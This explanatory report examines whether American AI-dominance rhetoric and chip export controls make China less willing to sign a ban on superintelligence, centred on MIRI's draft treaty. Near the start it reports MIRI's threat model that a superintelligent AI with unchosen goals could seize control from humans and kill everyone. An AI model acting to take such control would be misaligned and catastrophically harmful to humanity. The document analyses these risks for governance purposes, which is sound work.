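# American AI dominance policy and China's willingness to accept a ban on superintelligence

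## What would a ban ask of China, and how could American policy stand in the way?

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they are trying to. Some researchers want governments to ban it through an international agreement that would halt any AI development that could lead to it. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so a ban would need both, and many people doubt that China would sign.

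Some people who doubt that China would accept a ban on superintelligence blame American policy. The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips and has announced that it means to win the AI race, so they think no Chinese leader would believe it if it then proposed that everybody stop. Others see those policies as leverage that could get China to negotiate. Still others think the policies hardly matter, because China has its own reasons to accept or refuse a ban.

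### Why some researchers want a ban

Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. During training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, need thousands of these chips.

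Nobody can examine a trained model's weights and say with confidence why it did one thing and not another, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, start their case for a ban with this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that a system far more capable than people, with goals nobody chose, could permanently take control from humans and would plausibly kill everyone in the process.

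Their case doesn't require certainty about this, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far higher than the risk governments tolerate in, for example, the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The survey shows how worried researchers are, not how great the danger is, but worry is also what leads a government to sign a ban. Leaders who don't share it have little reason to give anything up, whatever Washington does.

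### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their proposal in November 2025 as a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Article I obliges each party not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. For legal purposes, they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce such a system, most of the text deals with activities well short of building one.

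An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither country can be outvoted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets the same limits on training, but its council has fifteen members and decides most things by majority, so China could lose a vote.

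The limits on training use a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which is roughly the number of sums that the chips do over a whole training run:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code, open their data to supervised inspection and use only approved techniques. They also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present.
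- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft forbids training altogether.
- For models that already exist, it forbids further training above 10²³ FLOP.

These numbers are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the upper limit. About thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because algorithms keep improving. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today.

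The draft also restricts research, because a cap on compute would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. The restrictions cover work on stronger general-purpose training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body decides which of this work must stop and which may continue under observation. Research for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

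A cap on computation is also of little use unless someone can check how much is being done, so much of the text is about chips. Within 120 days, each country has to move every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. It would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A group with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore do some unmonitored training, but it would struggle to produce a forbidden model. Monitors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory that they can't monitor has to stop making them.

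Each party would verify that the other is keeping the agreement. In the data centres, this could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computing jobs to check that the declarations were true. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Outside the data centres, both countries would use satellites and their intelligence services, interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also call challenge inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than twenty of these inspections a year.

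### What China would have to do and allow

China would have to stop its companies from training frontier models. American officials would be present in Chinese data centres and could refuse permission for a Chinese training run, as Chinese officials could in the United States. The Chinese government would register the location, type and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters. This would presumably expose smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

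Several other duties look harder still for Beijing:

- It could not punish a citizen who reported a violation in good faith, and other parties would offer that person asylum.
- If credible evidence pointed to a forbidden project in China, other parties could sabotage it or, as a last resort, attack it militarily. China would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a measured action of this kind.
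- To withdraw, it would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters.
- It would have to live with some arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The draft's commentary suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some of the terms protect China. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so as the text stands, China and the United States could each block an inspection of their own sites. This probably makes both countries more willing to sign the agreement but less able to trust it, and it leaves much of the checking to their intelligence agencies.

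The draft's terms on chips could both help and hurt China. American export controls forbid selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, or require a licence to do so. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, so signing could get China more chips than it can legally buy now. Transfers of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption and need consensus in the Council, so Washington could keep refusing them. Those refusals, together with the limits on manufacturing research, might keep China's chip industry behind its rivals for as long as the agreement lasts, which could be decades.

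The United States would also make sacrifices. Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the downsides of their plan. But companies in both countries could keep running most of their existing models, which would favour whichever country has the better ones when the agreement is signed.

### Why a ban without China fails

Scher and colleagues don't think that the United States could do this alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, but said nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. MIRI's governance team makes the same point in a post on countries that stay outside an agreement, arguing that if the leader stops, the country in second place catches up and carries on. Scher and colleagues also estimated that even a deal between the United States and China would fail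 in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

Enforcing a ban would also require China's participation. The plan for dealing with holdouts is mostly to deny them chips, which works because so few companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. According to the post, if China joined the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. But China is trying to build every step of the chip supply chain for itself, so if it stayed out, it would be the largest holdout and the one best able to make its own chips.

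If China stayed out of an American-led ban, the ban would look to Beijing much like today's export controls with more countries behind them. The draft sets a presumption of denial on chip sales to countries that haven't joined, and the post adds import bans on their AI services and sabotage of their forbidden projects.

### The claim, link by link

The claim that American policy stands in the way of a ban holds only if American policy signals an intent to dominate, Beijing reads it that way, and that reading makes Beijing less willing to sign.

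The United States has openly said that it seeks dominance in AI. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2025 executive order reproduced by the Benton Institute, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the aim that the United States "continues to dominate globally". These statements leave open what kind of dominance. It could mean that the world buys American technology, that the American military keeps an edge, or that an American company builds superintelligence first. Only the last contradicts a ban outright. Evidence of which kind the government is pursuing can come from its orders and speeches, and also from what it restricts, funds and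 allows.

Chinese documents, speeches and scholarship can show how Beijing interprets American policy, but they need to be read with some care. The Chinese government loses nothing by complaining of containment, its term for American efforts to hold back China's development, and may gain a bargaining point, whether or not it believes the complaint. Texts written for Chinese readers are probably better evidence. Decisions that require China to give something up, such as paying more for worse chips to depend less on American ones, are better still.

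The effect on China's willingness to sign is the hardest part to establish, because it concerns a choice that China hasn't faced and an American policy that doesn't exist. The closest available evidence is whether China became more forthcoming when Washington softened, the reasons Chinese officials give for turning proposals down, and China's record in other agreements. The effect could also run in the opposite direction, because a country that expects to lose a race has a reason to want it called off. Or there may be hardly any effect. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If that is the obstacle, a friendlier American policy wouldn't remove it.

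Some people make the much stronger claim that China would join only after a visible American first move, meaning a restraint the United States adopts before China commits to any. This would be false if China refused even after such a move, or if the two countries could move together. MIRI's draft describes a path in which they move together. The two heads of state begin with a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later the governments notify each other of major training runs, and only after that do they negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues call the path hypothetical, so it shows at most that a sequence without a first move is conceivable. Earlier arms control is a better test, because one can check who moved first and what China did next.

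### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

In American official statements from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" may mean any artificial intelligence. On 29 September President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, refers to the meaning of artificial intelligence in existing US law. That meaning is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which includes a program that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies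 to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

The administration uses "super intelligence", as two words, to mean AI in general, while the industry and people who want a ban use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes humans at nearly everything. The spelling isn't a safe guide to the meaning, since the rebrand appears as one word even in the headline of Giella's article. Agencies are also inconsistent. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme for the AI supply chain, presents it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then goes back to "AI" four times. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that in November a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have caused a nationwide grounding of flights. Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around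 here", though he was talking about ordinary software.

An American official who promises leadership in "super intelligence" may therefore mean only leadership in AI, though a reader in Beijing could easily think the official means more. Under the American definition, the "super intelligence" dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 covers all AI.

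## What has Washington said about winning the AI race?

Members of both parties wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI well before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021. In the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director describes the mission Congress gave it as maintaining the American advantage in AI. In December 2024, a House task force with a Republican chair and a Democratic co-chair published 273 pages of recommendations. In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) describe the recommendations' focus as the global race for leadership in AI innovation.

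The most direct call for a race to superintelligence also came from both parties. In November 2024, all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report first recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, after the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI often means AI about as capable as people, but the commission's definition includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. That is superintelligence, so the commission wanted the government to fund what a ban would forbid. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which gives them priority over other orders.

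The recommendation was only advisory, and the Trump administration has since left private companies to build frontier models. But Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. So if talk of a race is an obstacle to a ban on superintelligence, it would probably remain one under a different president.

### Dominance becomes official policy

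Three days after he took office, Trump signed the executive order that made AI dominance American policy. The text in the Federal Register doesn't mention China. Its stated aims are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and most of its instructions are about undoing President Biden's AI rules. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving dominance.

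In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the United States leads in AI "and our administration plans to keep it that way" (quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*). According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he then accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for their armies, spying and propaganda, and promised to block such efforts. He almost certainly had China in mind. Deseret News (2025) reported that he also refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

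*'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) reports that Vance warned in the speech against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI capabilities. This is the part of the speech most at odds with a ban, which would require such coordination. However, he was speaking to governments that might buy Chinese technology or work with Chinese companies, and he wasn't discussing a treaty in which both sides give something up.

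### What is in the AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of the policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the introduction, his senior advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compare the AI race to the space race and call the plan a "roadmap to victory".

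The plan also says that whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The race it describes is mainly for customers, standards and military strength. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but it says America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which would commit the country to reaching superintelligence first if anybody came close.

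The plan has three parts, which its authors call pillars:

- **Innovation.** Federal agencies should remove rules that slow AI down and may withhold some AI funding from states whose own rules are too strict. The government should encourage openly available models, spread AI through the civil service and the armed forces, and pay for research into new kinds of AI.
- **Infrastructure.** The government should speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and offer federal land for them. "Build, Baby, Build!" is the authors' summary.
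- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States should sell its AI to friendly countries, keep advanced chips from adversaries and test frontier models for national security risks.

An American government that signed a treaty like MIRI's draft would have to give up part of the plan. The plan prioritizes funding research into "transformative paradigms" that increase what AI can do, and the draft would restrict much of that research. The two also conflict over training, because nobody could build the world's most powerful model while obeying the draft's cap on compute.

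Other parts of the plan would be useful under a ban. The plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. Scher and colleagues begin their case for stopping from the same point. The plan proposes that the Pentagon's research agency run a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, mainly so that the United States can use AI in its most sensitive military work. It also calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects and suggests using location features in advanced chips to check that none are in "countries of concern", both of which inspectors would need under a ban.

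### China, allies and international bodies

The plan names China in only a few places. It calls for government scientists to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also notes that China has expanded its electricity grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries" and "rivals", mostly in passages on technology that the United States should withhold.

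America's AI Action Plan lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several other organisations that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. It says too many of these proposals impose burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or show the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An article in Tech Policy Press observed that the regulation seems to annoy Washington more than the Chinese influence does. The plan calls for American diplomats to use these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and doesn't propose leaving them.

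Under the plan, allies should buy American hardware, models and software, which the United States would offer to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". They should also copy American export controls. For allies that sell China what American companies may not, the plan suggests tariffs, or a rule that extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Analysts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found the plan's tone somewhat antagonistic, with partners appearing largely as potential customers or obstacles. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed a White House order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which aims to have other countries adopt American standards and "governance models" as well as American products.

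The plan does not propose any agreement with China, not even a hotline for accidents or an exchange of safety research. It proposes international cooperation only with allies and partners, including on screening orders for synthetic DNA, although China has much the same interest as the United States in stopping a home-made pathogen.

That omission is only weak evidence that Washington would refuse a deal. The plan is presented as a set of near-term tasks for federal agencies, and it doesn't rule out talks with rivals. In September 2026 the same administration announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing. A better reason for doubt is that the plan treats American leadership as something to keep indefinitely. A country could promise not to use AI in certain attacks and still keep its lead, but a ban would freeze the technology that the lead depends on.

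### Trump's statements in September 2026

Trump returned to the theme in September 2026, when several American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was leading China and would continue to. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presented the statement as a rejection of the leaders' fears. A week later, according to *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (Bolt, 2026), Trump predicted that AI would be bigger than the internet and made clear that he wouldn't stifle it.

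The next day, at the United Nations, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and declared that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

This may not rule out every ban, though it sounds as if it does. A president can object to an international body that overrules the United States and still accept a bargain with one other country. MIRI's draft is closer to such a bargain, since it gives the United States a veto. But it would also put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which Trump would very likely call foreign control. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is even harder to reconcile with a ban. If the winner takes everything, stopping makes sense only for a country that expects to lose or thinks nobody can win safely.

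### Could talk of a race start one?

Some researchers think this language could produce the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues explain this as a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, so the rival responds and both end up worse off. Suppose Chinese leaders don't currently aim to build superintelligence first, but they hear American officials announce a race for dominance and hear that the winner could dominate the world. They might then start racing because losing would be intolerable, even if they would rather nobody raced. Americans would take the new Chinese programme as proof that they had been right.

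The argument depends on China not racing already. Rendall and colleagues say that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues say that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They also cite *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, to support their point that racing would encourage secrecy and make joint safety research much harder.

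Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the government during the drafting of the Action Plan, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI could benefit from this warning even if it is true, so its interest is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

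The reasoning behind the self-fulfilling argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Public behaviour is a poor guide to a project that a government would want to hide. Rendall and colleagues predict only that China "may feel compelled" to race in response, and they don't give an example of a Chinese decision that American rhetoric changed.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that American rhetoric has pushed China to race. American officials have spoken of keeping their lead in AI since at least 2021, and the congressional commission called for a race to AGI in November 2024. Almost two years later, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing. Perhaps the rhetoric has little effect. Or perhaps it will matter only once Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously, since Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers tend to dismiss the idea as science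 fiction. In that case, the rhetoric could still push China to race later.

It is also difficult to separate what Washington says from what it does. Chinese leaders can see American chip restrictions, investment and models, and if those are what worry them, gentler speeches would change little. Some American actions also conflict with the talk of winning. Rendall and colleagues concede that the American government has not raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

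American politicians have cited the AI race as a reason to limit regulation. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the measure never became law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force on AI litigation and called for a national framework to override conflicting state laws. According to the White House text, the framework would ensure that the United States "wins the AI race, as we must". Opponents of regulation also have other motives, so the race may be more a justification for their position than its cause.

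Talk of winning the race may make Washington less likely to offer a ban, whatever Beijing thinks. A president who has argued that state laws could make America lose the race would have to explain why the country can now stop training frontier models altogether.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

Defenders of the language say American officials didn't invent the contest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report describes a Chinese strategy to dominate chips, aviation, batteries, robotics and AI globally, and a broader aim of displacing the United States as the leading power. It also lists Chinese military exercises around Taiwan and violent actions against Philippine ships. If this is right, the rivalry would continue even if officials dropped the word "race". Supporters of the Action Plan think the United States should respond by competing well, and the R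 Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomes the plan for that reason.

The reply is convincing about the rivalry but much less so about a race to superintelligence, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. A government can subsidise AI, batteries and aircraft, and want its companies to lead the world in all three, without trying to build a system that outthinks everybody. Two countries competing in this way could still agree to ban superintelligence. American officials make this possibility harder to see when they describe the whole contest as one race that somebody must win.

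There is also an argument for racing first and agreeing later. Rendall and colleagues discuss the version that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, a declared aim of winning is compatible with a later agreement and may even be the way to get one.

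Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without doing Americans more harm than they could bear. It also requires Washington to want a safety regime once it is ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under human control. That is slightly harsh, since the Action Plan proposes research on controlling AI. But the Action Plan doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough, or what the United States would offer China once it had one.

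## How do chip export controls affect China's reasons to sign?

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" over China in advanced chips. Previously, he said, the government had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department published the first broad controls on selling AI chips to China.

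Anyone in Beijing who suspects that Washington wants to hold China back can quote that sentence. But the controls also let the United States withhold chips that Chinese companies badly want, and it could offer to release them if China signed a ban. Which effect matters more depends on how much China values the chips and whether Washington would ever make the offer.

### What the rules cover

From October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, or equipment for factories that make advanced chips. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), BIS also widened the rules that apply American export law to foreign products. Controls limited to American-made goods would have missed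 Nvidia's best chips, which are manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

A chip fell under the 2022 rule if it met both of these conditions:

- It scored at least 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Slow connections hold back a training run that is spread over thousands of chips.

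Nvidia's A100, its standard AI chip until 2022, met both conditions. The company then made versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek used one of these versions, the H800, for the models that made it famous.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections, which stopped sales of the H800. BIS also added controls on more types of chipmaking machine and extended the licence requirement for such machines to 21 more countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400, the threshold for a lower tier of controls. In December 2024 BIS added another 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. The stated goal this time was to impair China's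 ability to produce advanced chips for AI, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

American officials have mostly justified the export controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. They have not made the argument for a ban, which is that superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it.

### Rules that Washington withdrew

A week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some models' weights and created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

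The new administration also went back and forth on sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which in practice ended sales. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, if the government got 25%.

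A BIS rule put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials previously refused such sales by default, but they now consider each one individually, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them and certify that American customers have enough chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

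Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Blackwell chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews reported the accusation in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), days after Kimi K3's release alarmed Silicon Valley. BIS (2026) had issued guidance that May telling exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate.

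A much broader rule followed on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s.
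- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

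In its announcement, BIS (2026) called AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips" and said it aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A ban on superintelligence would have to be far stricter. MIRI's draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 760 H100s would reach in about two weeks at the speed MIRI assumes for its own limit on clusters. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the new threshold and still train a model that the draft forbids, though the model would be weak by current standards.

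*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, at least one senior official has already treated the controls as adjustable to protect relations with China.

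Congress may soon tighten limits on chip sales to China. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tang reported that other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for chip sales and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

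### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

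The controls probably explain a good part of this gap. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC can, because American controls restrict sales of the lithography machines that print the densest chips. Somala and Bye think China probably won't have its own machines of this kind until after 2030. But Nvidia and TSMC were ahead before 2022, so some of the gap would exist without the controls.

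Epoch AI also compared individual data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used the number and size of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside, and estimated that the site's computing power was equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

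China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the models were only about six months behind. Chinese companies have stayed this close partly by finding cheaper ways to train and partly by renting chips abroad. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

American companies and the American government are now making it harder for Chinese companies to develop AI models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects each one to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese company, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter said a new US rule could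 delay it into 2027.

Unnamed people described these expectations a week after the rule took effect, and they may be wrong. Part of Z.AI's delay also comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, and Washington could not simply offer to remove those safeguards in a negotiation. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model about a quarter of the size of the delayed one and said that a new design let it perform like models roughly three or four times as large.

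### Why the controls might make China refuse

The US government wanted the largest possible lead in AI and set out to impair China's chip industry. If it then proposed a treaty to cap everyone's AI training, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the treaty was a new way to protect that lead. MIRI's draft treaty would do little to remove the suspicion, because it would let the United States keep refusing to sell China chipmaking equipment.

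The controls also push China to make its own chips. Every Huawei chip that can replace an Nvidia chip reduces the value of an American offer to trade chips for China's signature. On this view, the United States has been using up its leverage by withholding its best chips for four years to slow China down. China may no longer need them by the time the United States wants to make that trade.

That could take a long time, though. Epoch AI forecasts that American chips will still be far better than Chinese ones in 2030. China also wanted independence before the controls. Jin and colleagues point out that technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. The controls probably made that policy urgent.

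Chip export controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" public code for language models, meaning they made their own copy to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the chip controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute.

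Both changes would make a ban harder to enforce. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, and more efficient training lets developers build more capable models without exceeding a cap on compute.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and other events at the time might also explain it. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese developers might have turned quickly to open models to catch up, regardless of which chips they could buy.

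### What Washington could trade

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed using chips as an incentive well before most of these events. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he suggests an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with internationally certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. The agreement would build on existing export controls. He thinks restricting supply could work better for chips than it does for nuclear technology, because so few companies could supply a country that stayed outside. Each of the restricted dual-use nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies capable of doing them.

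Belfield's plan regulates frontier training and doesn't forbid it, so a country that joins gets chips it can use to compete. Under a ban, China could use more chips to run existing models. That would be worth something, since Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei can't meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad as a result. But China could not use the chips to train a frontier model, so it would gain much less from them than under Belfield's plan. Chips are therefore probably a better reward for accepting regulation than for accepting a ban.

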